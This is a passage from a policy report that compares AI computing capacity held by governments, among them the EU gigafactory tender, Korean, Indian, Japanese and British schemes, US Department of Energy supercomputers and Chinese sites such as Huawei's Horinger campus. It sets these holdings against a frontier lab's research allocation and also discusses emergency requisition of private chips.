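The schedule has slipped several times. In draft slides from 2025, EuroHPC JU planned to open the formal call in the last quarter of that year. The call opened on 30 July 2026, with a deadline of 12 November. Three weeks before that deadline, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that no bids had arrived and that the Commission had moved the deadline to 3 December. The extension suggests that some bidders or governments were not ready. The absence of bids at that stage is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because companies often submit large bids at the last moment.

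On 5 November, EuroHPC JU moved the deadline for the medium sites again, to 4 February 2027, so that member states could finish their budget procedures. It kept the December deadline for the large sites.

Several groups have declared an interest:

- **Nordic and Baltic countries.** Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Verda and Skeleton want to link sites in Oulu (Finland), Iru (Estonia) and Valmiera (Latvia) with one in Sweden, as reported by Stan (2026), in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*. These countries belong to Lot 1, so the group has until February.
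- **Spain.** The Spanish bid brings together the state technology company SETT, Telefónica, the builder ACS, the bank Santander, the AI company Multiverse Computing and the Catalan government. In September, Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026) described it as far from meeting the EU's deadlines.
- **Germany.** Polarise (2026), a cloud company based in Düsseldorf, announced in August that it intended to bid as part of a consortium.

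The Nordic-Baltic plan has to concentrate much of its hardware in one place, because a project spread over several countries must have at least 75,000 units at a single site. If only one site reaches that size, the EU divides its money among the sites in proportion to their chips.

EuroHPC JU expects to select the winners in early 2027, according to *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), and they will have up to 18 months from signing their contracts to open phase 1. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) gave mid-2028 as the target, but a large site with a contract signed in March 2027 could take until September 2028. Medium sites will probably open later because their bids are due two months after the others. Phase 2 needs money from the next EU budget and may take another 12 months, so no site is likely to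 reach full size before 2029.

### South Korea, India, Japan and Britain

South Korea has the largest of the other plans. In October 2025, Nvidia, the Korean government and four Korean companies announced that the country would get over 260,000 Nvidia chips. The government is to get about 50,000, Samsung, SK Group and Hyundai Motor Group about 50,000 each, and the internet company Naver 60,000. If all are Blackwell chips at 2.53 H100e each, the total is about 660,000 H100e and the government's share is about 127,000. Companies will get about four fifths of the chips and use them for their own factories, products and cloud services.

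The Korean government had already started buying chips, setting aside 1.46 trillion won in 2025 for about 13,000 of them. Roughly 10,000 are B200s and the rest are H200s, for a total of about 26,000 H100 equivalents. Three cloud companies, NHN Cloud, Kakao and Naver Cloud, install and run the chips. They reserve most of the capacity for the government, which gives computing time to universities, start-ups and national model projects.

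Korea's National AI Computing Centre shows how the terms of a public stake can deter bidders. The government first wanted a 51% stake and the right to make its partners buy that stake back, and no one bid in two rounds in 2025. After it cut the public stake to below 30% and dropped the buyback condition, a group led by Samsung SDS made the only bid. The centre is due to have 15,000 chips by 2028 and 50,000 by 2030. The EU takes no stake in its gigafactories, which avoids that obstacle but also gives up a share of any profits.

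India subsidises the use of chips rather than construction. The IndiaAI Mission, which the government approved in March 2024, invites cloud companies to offer chips at agreed prices and pays up to 40% of the bill for approved users. Start-ups and researchers pay about 65 rupees (roughly $0.75) per GPU-hour. The first target was 10,000 chips. By early 2026 companies had offered about 38,000, and the government announced another 20,000. These figures count the chips suppliers have agreed to provide. They don't show how many approved users have at any time, because suppliers can rent idle chips to other customers. The pool also mixes slow and fast models, so its total in H100e could differ a good deal from 38,000.

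India allocated 4,096 H100s to a single company, the Bengaluru start-up Sarvam, for six months to train models in Indian languages. That is about 18 million GPU-hours, nearly 13 times the maximum award in Britain's AI Open Access call. Sarvam released a model with 105 billion parameters in February 2026.

Japan's industry ministry pays up to half the cost when domestic cloud companies install AI chips. It classes cloud computing as a critical supply under an economic security law. In 2024 it promised up to ¥50.1 billion to Sakura Internet and ¥42.1 billion to SoftBank. Sakura had 2,000 H100s running by August 2024 and plans to have about 10,000 chips by March 2028. SoftBank reported having more than 10,000 chips in July 2025. In return, the state gets domestic suppliers but no computing time of its own. A separate ministry programme, GENIAC, subsidises computing for developers of Japanese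 models. NVIDIA's planned site with Noetra would be far larger than Sakura's or SoftBank's fleet.

Britain's AI Growth Zones involve the least public spending on computing. The government picks areas for data centres and offers quicker planning decisions, help with grid connections and, in some places, cheaper electricity. Companies pay for the buildings and chips and decide who uses them, so naming a zone does not in itself add computing capacity. By January 2026 the government had named five zones: Culham in Oxfordshire, the North East of England, North Wales, South Wales and Lanarkshire in Scotland. It estimates that Britain will need at least 6 gigawatts of data-centre capacity suited to AI by 2030.

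| Scheme | Promised | Progress | What the state can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories | at least 600,000 units, about 731,000 H100e with Rubin | no chips; first bids due December 2026 | hours it buys |
| South Korea | over 260,000 chips, about 50,000 for the government | about 13,000 bought for the government in 2025 | most of the government-funded chips |
| India | 10,000 chips at first | about 38,000 on offer by early 2026 | subsidised hours for approved users |
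| Japan (Sakura Internet) | about 10,000 chips by March 2028 | 2,000 by August 2024 | none by right |
| Britain's AI Growth Zones | no chip target; part of a national need for 6 GW by 2030 | five zones named by January 2026 | none by right |

India and Korea moved faster than the EU partly because they used companies that already had data centres. The EU is asking new groups of companies to find sites, power and several billion euros before it pays anything.

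### Whether the gigafactories will find users

The Commission argues mainly that gigafactories would make Europe more independent. European companies and governments now depend on foreign clouds for most large AI work, and gigafactories would let them train and run models under European law. The sites would also give European software and chip makers a large customer. Bidders must plan to have a European software stack within four years of opening, and the Commission hopes European-designed processors will follow.

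Private investors might not build such sites without help. A bank that lends billions for a data centre wants a long contract with a reliable customer, and most European AI companies are too young or too small to sign one. An early order from a public buyer reduces that problem. The off-take model also protects taxpayers from some of the risk of delay, since payments begin only after a site has passed a technical audit.

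Critics doubt that European customers will fill the rest of the capacity. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that the call lets American hyperscalers act as main customers. In its analysis for a proposed cloud law, the Commission found that data-centre operators in Europe already often lease new space to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, because these companies' contracts help them recover their investment sooner. Public money meant to reduce dependence on these companies could therefore help finance more capacity for them.

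The Commission has partly anticipated this. A company controlled from within the EU must coordinate each gigafactory, a public body must approve access that could threaten European interests, and bidders must explain how they will attract more European customers over time. But hyperscalers can run their own part of a site without meeting the sovereignty rules that apply to the rest. In March, the German AI industry association KI Bundesverband (2026) had asked EuroHPC to exclude consortia in which non-European hyperscalers have a dominant or controlling position. The final rules keep foreign companies from controlling the coordinator, but a foreign company could still rent most of the chips.

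If chip rents stay as high as they were in 2026, a gigafactory with spare chips in 2028 should be able to rent them out to someone. It is much less certain that European AI developers would pay market prices for them. British start-ups rushed to get time on Isambard-AI, but that is poor evidence of such demand because the time was free.

Open Future also questions whether Europe needs sites of this kind, because European AI may develop towards smaller specialised models that can run on modest machines. Most European institutions have so far trained small models, which would support this view. But they could not get enough chips to train much bigger ones, so their past use of computing is a poor guide to what they would do with more chips.

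Buying computing time in Europe does not remove the dependence on American hardware. Stan's two main reservations in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (2026) are this dependence and the small amount of money already committed. The Commission's approach is to secure supply first and develop alternatives later. It has signed letters of intent with AMD, NVIDIA and Qualcomm, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*, and bidders may reserve some purchases for European start-ups. These letters do not oblige the US government to allow exports. But European owners would keep control of chips already installed, so a later export ban would hurt expansion more than existing service.

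In a 2024 report on earlier AI programmes, the European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's spending, found that the Commission had not coordinated investment effectively with member states or monitored the results systematically. The gigafactory rules address some of this by requiring national commitments in advance and audits before payment. Yet the Commission had to extend the Lot 1 deadline because several governments had not finished their budgets, so coordination remains a problem.

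Delay does more harm here than in most infrastructure projects because worldwide sales of compute are growing fast while the gigafactories' minimum sizes stay fixed. A site that just meets its minimum would be much smaller relative to the market in 2028 than in 2026. EuroHPC could reduce this problem by giving points for size without an upper limit, though that would favour the richest bidders. Under the present rules, whether Europe gets closer to 0.7 million or 1.8 million H100e depends mainly on how much compute the companies think they can sell.

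## Computing held by the American and Chinese states

The United States and China can get AI chips more easily than other states, because American companies design most of the world's AI chips and China has its own chip industry. Even so, the AI machines that either government is known to own are small compared with a commercial campus. El Capitan, probably the US government's largest running AI computer, has about 44,000 H100e. Solstice, a planned machine near Chicago, would have about 253,000, but companies may keep some of its computing time. The best-measured AI site in China has about 81,000 H100e and belongs to Huawei, which is not state-owned.

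### The Genesis Mission

Most of the US government's new AI machines serve the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads the mission because its national laboratories house the government's largest computers. The aim is to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

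The Genesis Mission spreads its resources over many projects. Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, reports that the Department of Energy picked the first 278 in July 2026, when the White House put federal commitments at more than $5 billion. The White House also announced a separate list of national challenges for participants, ranging from chronic disease and the power grid to the design of weapons systems. By October the total was 297 projects, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026).

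Funding for Genesis is not secure. Darío Gil, who runs the programme, said in Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) that it would last only if Congress appropriated more for research and passed a law to make the mission permanent. Gil has also denied reports that his office was diverting other research funds to Genesis.

Companies also contribute, but some of the sums are small. Microsoft offered $40 million in cloud and AI credits over three years, enough to rent 1,000 to 1,300 H100e for the whole period at $1.20 to $1.50 per H100e-hour.

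### American machines in late 2026

| Machine | Laboratory | AI chips | H100e | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore | about 44,500 AMD MI300A | 44,000 | running |
| Aurora | Argonne | about 63,700 Intel Max 1550 | 27,000 or 54,000 | running |
| Lux | Oak Ridge | over 4,000 AMD MI355X | about 10,200 | running since autumn 2026 |
| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | 25,300 | due in 2026, probably not running by 20 November |
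| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | 253,000 | planned |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD MI430X | unknown | due in 2028 |
| Mission and Vision | Los Alamos | Nvidia Rubin | unknown | planned |

Aurora's lower value uses its Intel chips' 16-bit rate and the higher one their 8-bit integer rate.

Lux is the newest working machine on the list. The Department of Energy (2025) promised to install it "at record speeds" by early 2026. It was still under construction in July, according to StorageReview's *AMD's Lux Becomes the First Genesis Mission Supercomputer*, and by then AMD expected funded projects to start in October. In November it entered the TOP500 ranking in 14th place. Oak Ridge National Laboratory rates it at 20 exaflops in 8-bit arithmetic, or about 10,100 H100e. Its 4,000 chips, at 2.54 H100e each, give almost the same total, so the laboratory must have used the dense rate.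 A single job may not get all 4,000 chips, because some of the servers run permanent services.

Lux has less than a quarter of El Capitan's capacity in H100e. When the department announced Lux, however, the laboratory's director, Stephen Streiffer, said that it would have three times the AI performance of El Capitan, which had scored 16.7 exaflops on an AI benchmark (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Three times that score is about 50 exaflops. Lux's peak is 40 exaflops in 4-bit arithmetic, so Streiffer may have been comparing Lux's theoretical peak at that precision with El Capitan's measured result at a higher one.

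*AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) described Lux on 20 November as the first Genesis Mission supercomputer to go live, which is indirect evidence that Equinox was not yet running. Parts of Equinox could already be on site, but its running compute should count as zero until Argonne announces a start.

### Converting Solstice

The sources agree on the size of the two Argonne machines. NVIDIA (2025) and Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* both give 100,000 Blackwell chips for Solstice and 10,000 for Equinox. Argonne gave 2026 as the delivery date for Equinox but set no date for Solstice. With the standard Blackwell chip, the conversion is:

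**100,000 chips × 2.53 = 253,000 H100e**

Solstice's reported power supports the count of 100,000 Blackwell chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. govt* describes Solstice as a 200-megawatt system, and that many chips need about 209 megawatts of IT power.

The same article gives a combined performance of 2,200 exaflops for Solstice and Equinox, but this figure is for 4-bit arithmetic and must assume sparsity, because it works out to 20 petaFLOP/s per chip. In dense 8-bit arithmetic, the two machines would reach about 550 exaflops, or 278,000 H100e.

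### How companies share the cost and the computing time

The Department of Energy usually buys its supercomputers outright, after a procurement that takes years. For Lux and the Argonne machines, it is instead partnering with companies that provide much of the money. At Oak Ridge, the laboratory provides the site and operates the machines, while AMD, HPE and Oracle design, build and co-finance them, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Super duper computer AMD does it again*. A department official told Reuters in October 2025 that the department and the companies would share the computing power.

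The government brings secure sites, power connections and scientists with large datasets, while the companies bring capital and early access to chips. The companies also get a demanding customer to test new hardware. Argonne linked its announcement to an executive order that speeds up federal permits for data centres, so a site on federal land may save a company time.

The partnerships separate ownership from operation more than usual. The federal government owns Oak Ridge, but a contractor, UT-Battelle, manages it, and Lux runs partly on Oracle's cloud software and services, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to Deliver DOE's Newest AI Supercomputers* (2025). At Argonne, Oracle also agreed to give the department immediate access to AI computers that Oracle already owns.

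Neither the department nor the companies have published how they will divide time on Solstice. The government could therefore have at most the machine's full 253,000 H100e, and an even split would give it about 126,000. Outsiders also can't tell whether a company could fill most of the machine with commercial work, or who would have priority if both sides wanted it at once. The European Union's gigafactory tender at least fixes the public budget, the contract length and the kinds of computing it buys.

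The department accepted partners because of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that the first phase of Stargate UAE, which has about as many chips and as much power as Solstice, cost $7.6 billion. The federal commitments announced for all of Genesis total about $5 billion.

The government will divide its share of Lux, whatever the size, among researchers. If companies took none of Lux and all 297 projects used it equally, each project would have about 13 chips, or 34 H100e. Some projects will need no time on Lux and others hundreds of chips, but the programme's design favours many scientific uses over one very large model.

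### Defence and intelligence

The nuclear weapons programme is the most open part of American national-security computing. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, uses El Capitan mainly to simulate nuclear weapons, since the United States no longer tests them with explosions. Most of that work is classified, so AI researchers outside the weapons laboratories have little access to the state-owned machine's 44,000 H100e.

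The agency is also planning two supercomputers at Los Alamos, Mission for classified work and Vision for open research. HPE will build both with Nvidia's Rubin chips, according to NNSA (2026). Their computing power can't be converted to H100e without a chip count, but each Rubin chip counts for 8.84 H100e, so 5,000 would be enough to match El Capitan.

Much less is public about computing at the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. They rent some of it. In December 2022 the Pentagon signed cloud contracts with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, worth up to $9 billion in total, for classified and unclassified data. Chips used under such contracts are normally counted in the companies' totals. No public count exists of the AI chips that defence and intelligence agencies own themselves, and the contract values don't show how much is spent on AI. Any ranking of American state machines therefore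 includes only those the government has disclosed.

### China's national computing network

China's main state plan for computing is called "East Data, West Computing". Most users are in the east, while land and electricity are cheaper in the west, so the government steers new data centres to western and northern hubs and links them to eastern cities. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that in 2023 China had 14 national supercomputing centres, 633 large or very large data centres and 60 "intelligent computing centres" built for AI.

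The plan involves several kinds of owner. The three big state-controlled telecom companies, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, build data centres, run the cables between them and sell cloud computing. City and provincial governments have set up many of the intelligent computing centres, often to attract AI companies to the area. Technology companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent build their own sites, sometimes with help from local governments.

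Ownership is hard to assign because several of these groups can be involved in a single site. A local investment company may pay for the building, a telecom company may operate it, Huawei may supply the chips, and a private AI developer may rent them. Published totals don't always separate these roles. China Telecom, for instance, has reported its own AI capacity combined with that of other companies connected to its platform.

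Chinese owners have also had good reason to disclose less about their computing since American export controls began, particularly if they hold smuggled Nvidia chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that even the US government can't know how China uses its chips unless cloud companies are required to identify their customers.

China's government is trying to make scattered data centres work together. A network that went into service in December 2025 connects 40 cities and reaches 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre, according to Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*. Introl, which installs data-centre equipment, repeats the operators' efficiency figure without saying what work they tested. A network like this adds no chips, but it can send separate jobs to centres that have free ones. Training one large model across cities is much harder.

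### Official totals and idle centres

Hanso reports that China's target for national computing capacity in 2025 was 300 exaflops in 32-bit arithmetic. This figure can't be converted into H100e. An H100 does about 67 teraFLOP/s of 32-bit arithmetic on its general-purpose circuits and about 495 in a faster, less precise mode for AI, so 300 exaflops equals 4.5 million H100s at the first rate or 0.6 million at the second. The national total also includes ordinary processors in ordinary data centres, so neither number is a count of AI chips.

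Some of the reported capacity may also be idle. Reuters reported in July 2025 that local governments had rushed to build computing centres and created a glut, with many centres using only 20% to 30% of their capacity. Officials were planning a state-run service to sell the surplus, and the three telecom companies would connect the centres.

That report is more than a year old, and other evidence points to a shortage. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that Chinese demand is growing faster than the supply of chips. Both accounts can be right, because a small centre with a few hundred older chips in a remote province is of little use to a company that wants tens of thousands of good ones in one place. If both are right, the idle centres inflate the official total without helping anyone train a large model.

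According to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each chip is less powerful. The tightest limit at present is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei in 2026, and that the gap will narrow to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese production grows.

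Because of software problems, the gap is wider in practice than it appears when measured in H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them. A state that relies on Chinese chips may therefore get less work out of them than their rated speed suggests.

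### Huawei's site at Horinger

Inner Mongolia is one of the national plan's hubs, and Huawei's campus there, at Horinger, is the Chinese AI site about which most is known. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that it has 81,000 H100e running, about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. They worked this out mainly from satellite images:

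1. **Find the AI buildings.** The campus has three zones of nearly identical buildings. Those in the north have few cooling towers, so they probably hold ordinary servers. That left four finished buildings with dense cooling.
2. **Estimate the power.** The cooling equipment implied that the four buildings could support 286 megawatts of IT power.
3. **Check which buildings are running.** Coloured "ghosts" in the images showed that fans were turning, and one building had what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. Three of the four buildings appeared to be working.
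4. **Fill them with chips.** The researchers assumed that each building got the mix of chips Huawei had been selling four months before it opened. They also allowed for empty racks, using a reported occupancy of about 76% for the wider Horinger area.
5. **Convert to H100e.** The result was about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, at 0.76 H100e each, and 8,000 older Ascend 910B chips.

The 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2, so the main finding holds even at the top of the interval. One weak point is the occupancy rate, which describes a whole district rather than Huawei's own buildings. If Huawei had filled every rack, the estimate would rise to about 107,000 H100e.

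Horinger's shortfall comes more from its chips than from its electricity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the IT power of the running buildings at 170 megawatts, which works out to 476 H100e per megawatt. A site using only Nvidia's Blackwell chips gets 1,210, and even one using only H100s gets 688. Cheap power in Inner Mongolia lowers the cost of running weak chips but can't make up for a shortage of them.

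Epoch AI expects the fourth building to bring the site's total to 104,000 H100e in late December 2026. A fifth, with room for about 100,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips, should raise it to 141,000 in early 2028.

### The largest holding in each country

El Capitan is probably the largest operating AI computer that the American state owns. Aurora would rank above it if its 8-bit integer rate were counted, but few developers train models in integer arithmetic. A secret machine could be larger than both. Equinox won't change this ranking when it opens, but Solstice will if the government gets more than about a sixth of its computing time. Solstice is the largest holding the government has announced, and its chip count is more certain than its opening date or the government's share of its time.

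China's largest AI site is easier to identify than the Chinese state's largest holding of AI computing. Cottier and Bye searched the main data-centre hubs and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Huawei's campus at Horinger. One is another Huawei campus, at Wuhu, and the other, at Bayin Ulanqab, belongs to VNET, a commercial data-centre company. Huawei says it is owned by its employees. The government has a great deal of influence over Huawei and could probably demand computing time, but that is different from owning the chips.

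The largest AI machine owned by a Chinese telecom company, a local government or the central government is unknown. LineShine, the Chinese supercomputer that leads the TOP500, is not a candidate because it has no AI chips. Sales figures make a huge undisclosed site of Huawei chips unlikely. By March 2026 Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips and 600,000 of the 910B to customers across China, roughly 800,000 H100e in all. A state site with 400,000 H100e would have needed half of that supply, while one the size of Horinger would have needed only a tenth and could more easily have escaped notice, especially if it also used Nvidia chips.

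## State holdings set against a lab's research allocation

The US Department of Energy has the largest state holding confirmed to be running. Its three main AI machines together have about 81,000 H100e, or 2.7% of the roughly 3 million that OpenAI probably gives to research at the end of 2026. OpenAI's figure could be as low as 1.5 million, which would raise the share to 5%.

### The holdings side by side

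Percentages in the table are shares of OpenAI's 3 million. The last column gives each state's largest single machine, on the generous assumption that one team gets all of it. For India, it gives the largest award on record instead.

| Holder | Running, late 2026 (H100e) | Being built or on order | Announced | Under state control now | Most for one project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Energy | 81,000 (2.7%) | 25,300 | 253,000, no date | 71,000–81,000 (2.4–2.7%) | 44,000 (1.5%) |
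| Saudi Arabia (Humain) | up to 48,000 (1.6%) | unknown | 186,000 in 2027 | up to 48,000, less what it rents out | up to 33,000 (1.1%) |
| South Korea (government-funded chips) | up to 26,000 (0.9%) | unknown | 127,000 for the government | most of the 26,000 | unknown |
| Germany and the EU | 24,000 (0.8%) | 15,000–25,000 | 731,000 at seven gigafactories | 24,000 (0.8%) | 24,000 (0.8%) |
| United Arab Emirates | at least 10,000 (0.3%) | 253,000 | 1.77 million more by 2028 | at least 10,000 (0.3%) | about 10,000 (0.3%) |
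| Britain | 6,900 (0.2%) | unknown | about 120,000 in all by 2030 | 6,900 (0.2%) | 5,448 (0.2%) |
| Japan | 6,100 (0.2%) | unknown | 152,000 around 2030 | 6,100 (0.2%) | 6,100 (0.2%) |
| India | unknown; 38,000 chips on offer | unknown | 20,000 more chips | the hours it subsidises | 4,096 (0.1%) |

The Emirati chips are in a government cloud in Abu Dhabi, not at Stargate UAE. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of 185 government-backed projects from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists the cloud as working, with more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, or about 10,000 H100e. An Abu Dhabi government department owns it and Oracle runs it. If G42 also had all 35,000 chips from its first large licence running and leased none of them out, the Emirati total would be about 100,000 H100e, more than the American total, but nobody has reported that this is the case.

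Humain's figure includes a Blackwell Ultra cluster that now serves customers alongside its AMD cluster. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA AI cloud* calls the Blackwell Ultra cluster a small part of the 600,000 Nvidia chips in Humain's plans. Some Saudi announcements would not add to the state's own total. Amazon, for example, would deploy and manage the 150,000 chips planned for Riyadh, according to AGBI. Others, such as the 200 megawatts of Qualcomm chips that Fortune (2025) describes, don't convert to H100e.

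China has no row because no one has published a figure for the chips its government owns. The big sites that outsiders have measured seem to belong to companies. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists Huawei's Wuhu campus at 53,000 H100e, corrected from 97,000, and now speculatively names ByteDance as the owner of the chips at VNET's Bayin Ulanqab site. Huawei's two campuses together have 134,000 H100e, or 4.5% of OpenAI's research allocation.

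The labs also add compute in steps larger than most of these holdings. On 31 October, Epoch AI raised its figure for Anthropic's Lake Mariner site from 59,000 to 293,000 H100e, an increase of 234,000, more than five times El Capitan's capacity.

### From chips owned to chips one project can use

A state's headline number shrinks in stages on its way to a researcher:

**compute for one project = chips owned × share running × share under state control × share open to one project**

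The first term is in H100e, and the other three lie between 0 and 1. Because the terms multiply, one low value can offset a large purchase.

**A Gulf campus.** The first phase of Stargate UAE should have 253,000 H100e. With nothing confirmed as running, the product today is zero. Once the phase opens, the second term becomes 1 and everything depends on the third. OpenAI is the tenant, and neither side has published any reserve for the state. Suppose the Emirates kept a fifth, the share of chip imports that G42 would get under the deal reported in 2025, and gave all of it to one team:

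**253,000 × 1 × 0.2 × 1 = 50,600 H100e**

That is 1.7% of OpenAI's research allocation at the end of 2026. A fifth is probably too high, since SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* predicts that American hyperscalers will also use G42's own chips. If OpenAI leases the whole phase, the share is zero regardless of how many chips G42 owns.

**A public research machine.** Isambard-AI has 5,448 H100e, and the British state controls all of it. The fourth term does the damage here. The largest award in the AI Open Access call was 1.4 million GPU-hours, out of the 47.7 million that the machine could supply in a year:

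**5,448 × 1 × 1 × 0.029 = about 160 H100e**

OpenAI's researchers have almost 19,000 times as much compute. A team that used its whole award in six months would have 320 chips during that period, which barely changes the comparison.

**An American national-laboratory machine.** Lux, at Oak Ridge, has about 10,200 H100e. The companies' share of its time is not public. If the Department of Energy gets half and divides it equally among the 297 Genesis Mission projects, each gets:

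**10,200 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.0034 = about 17 H100e**

An equal split among projects is unrealistic, but even a single project given the department's entire half would have only 5,100 H100e. If the department received half of Solstice, it could give one project up to 126,500 H100e, the most on any listed American state-backed machine, but only by turning away all other users.

The three examples fail at different points, so they need different remedies. Buying more chips would help Britain, but in Abu Dhabi it would mostly help the tenant unless the lease reserved some of the chips for the state.

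### Three tests of closeness

A holder's compute could count as close to a frontier lab's in at least three ways. The most demanding is to match a leading lab's whole research allocation, which is about 3 million H100e at OpenAI.

A lower bar is the research allocation of the smallest of the five labs, probably SpaceXAI. Its parent company's Colossus 2 site had 1.475 million H100e in November 2026, according to Epoch AI. Google rents about 280,000 of these, and Reflection AI's contract covers about 46,000 more at the price Google pays. Anthropic's share is not public, but at the same price its payments to SpaceX would cover all of Colossus 1 plus 100,000 to 550,000 H100e of Colossus 2. That leaves SpaceXAI with 0.6 to 1.05 million H100e. If it gives half to two thirds of this to research, the allocation is 0.3 to 0.7 million H100e, and 0.5 million is a fair middle value.

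The third test is whether a holder could complete one frontier training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, published in late 2025, projected that the largest run two years later could use about 2.5 million H100e. The compute used in the largest runs has been growing four- to fivefold a year, so the largest run in late 2026 would need roughly 0.5 to 0.6 million. If some of that growth comes from longer runs rather than more chips, the 2026 figure is higher. A holder with half the chips could still complete the run in twice the time, though the model would be out of date sooner.

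| Holding | Status | Leading lab's research (3 million) | Smallest lab's research (0.5 million) | One frontier run (0.55 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Energy's three machines | running | 3% | 16% | 15% |
| Humain's chips | running | 2% | 10% | 9% |
| Jupiter | running | 1% | 5% | 4% |
| Stargate UAE, first phase | being built | 8% | 51% | 46% |
| Solstice | announced | 8% | 51% | 46% |
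| South Korea's whole order of 260,000 chips | announced | 22% | 132% | 120% |
| Seven EU gigafactories at minimum size | announced | 24% | 146% | 133% |
| Stargate UAE, full gigawatt | announced | 67% | 404% | 367% |

No project now running passes any of the tests. Three announced projects would pass the second and third, but only if they opened today and the state took every chip from the companies involved. The Korean government's own part of the order is 127,000 H100e, a quarter of the smallest lab's research allocation. The EU and its member states would control at most 44,000 H100e across all seven gigafactories in their first phase.

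The comparison is even less favourable to the states once build times are included. By the time Stargate UAE reaches a gigawatt, around January 2028, OpenAI's research allocation should be between 7 and 15 million H100e. The whole site would then equal 13% to 29% of that allocation instead of 67%. The site would also fall just short of the 2.5 million H100e that Epoch AI projects for the largest run of late 2027. A state that kept a fifth of the site would have 404,000 H100e, or 3% to 6% of OpenAI's research allocation.

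Japan's FugakuNEXT would have 25 times the compute of ABCI 3.0, but OpenAI also plans to expand. *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, by taekim, reports that OpenAI has told investors it plans to have 30 gigawatts by 2030. At the efficiency of Nvidia's Rubin chips, that would be about 106 million H100e. If half went to research, FugakuNEXT's 152,000 H100e would equal 0.3% of OpenAI's research allocation, about the same share as ABCI 3.0's today. OpenAI may well miss its target, but even if it reached only a fifth of it, FugakuNEXT would equal less than 2% of its research allocation.

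State holdings compare better with an older training run, Meta's 32,000-chip run of 2025. El Capitan has enough compute for a run of that size, and Humain's AMD cluster just about does if all 13,000 chips have arrived. A few governments could therefore train a model on the scale of those from early 2025, if they had the staff and the data.

### Requisition in an emergency

These figures count only the compute that states already control. In an emergency, a government could also take over private chips, and the United States has by far the most to take. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, the five hyperscalers, all American, owned about 14 million H100e at the end of 2025. OpenAI's entire research allocation at the time was equal to 6% of that.

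American law makes it easier for the government to get priority use of private computers than to seize them. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other orders and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. The act originally let the president requisition property too, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. In 1952 the Supreme Court had stopped President Truman from running steel mills he had seized during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorised the seizure. A president today would therefore probably order computing time from Amazon or Microsoft and pay for it. Congress could also pass a new law allowing seizure, and might do so quickly in a crisis.

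In Britain, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows ministers to requisition property through emergency regulations. These lapse after 30 days, so ministers would have to keep renewing them to cover a training run of several months. Britain also has much less to requisition. By CNAS's count, the United States and China have 90% of the computing power needed for frontier AI. According to Epoch AI's trade data, all other countries together had about 3.6 million H100e at the end of 2025. OpenAI's research allocation at the time was 870,000 H100e, and few of those countries' governments could have found that much on their own soil.

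Chinese companies had between 1.3 and 2.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. That was nominally one and a half to three times OpenAI's research allocation, and a 2010 law on defence mobilisation lets the Chinese state requisition civilian resources. But the chips are spread across many places, and a large share are Huawei's, which are harder to program. Requisitioning them would also stop the work of Alibaba, DeepSeek and the other developers that the government wants to succeed.

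The Emirates have the same option on a smaller scale, since Stargate UAE stands on their territory and the government could order the tenant out. If it did so after the first phase opens, it would gain a quarter of a million H100e but lose the OpenAI and Oracle engineers who run the site, and it would probably never receive another American chip.

Requisition is therefore a serious objection for two countries. Even there, it would move compute from one group of researchers to another without adding any. A government that took a lab's chips without its code and staff would have no research programme to run on them, so it would probably have to take over or hire the lab as well.

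### Pooling between allies

Several proposals would have governments do frontier research together. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues outline an international AI Safety Project that would give leading researchers compute and access to advanced models. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only body in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI.

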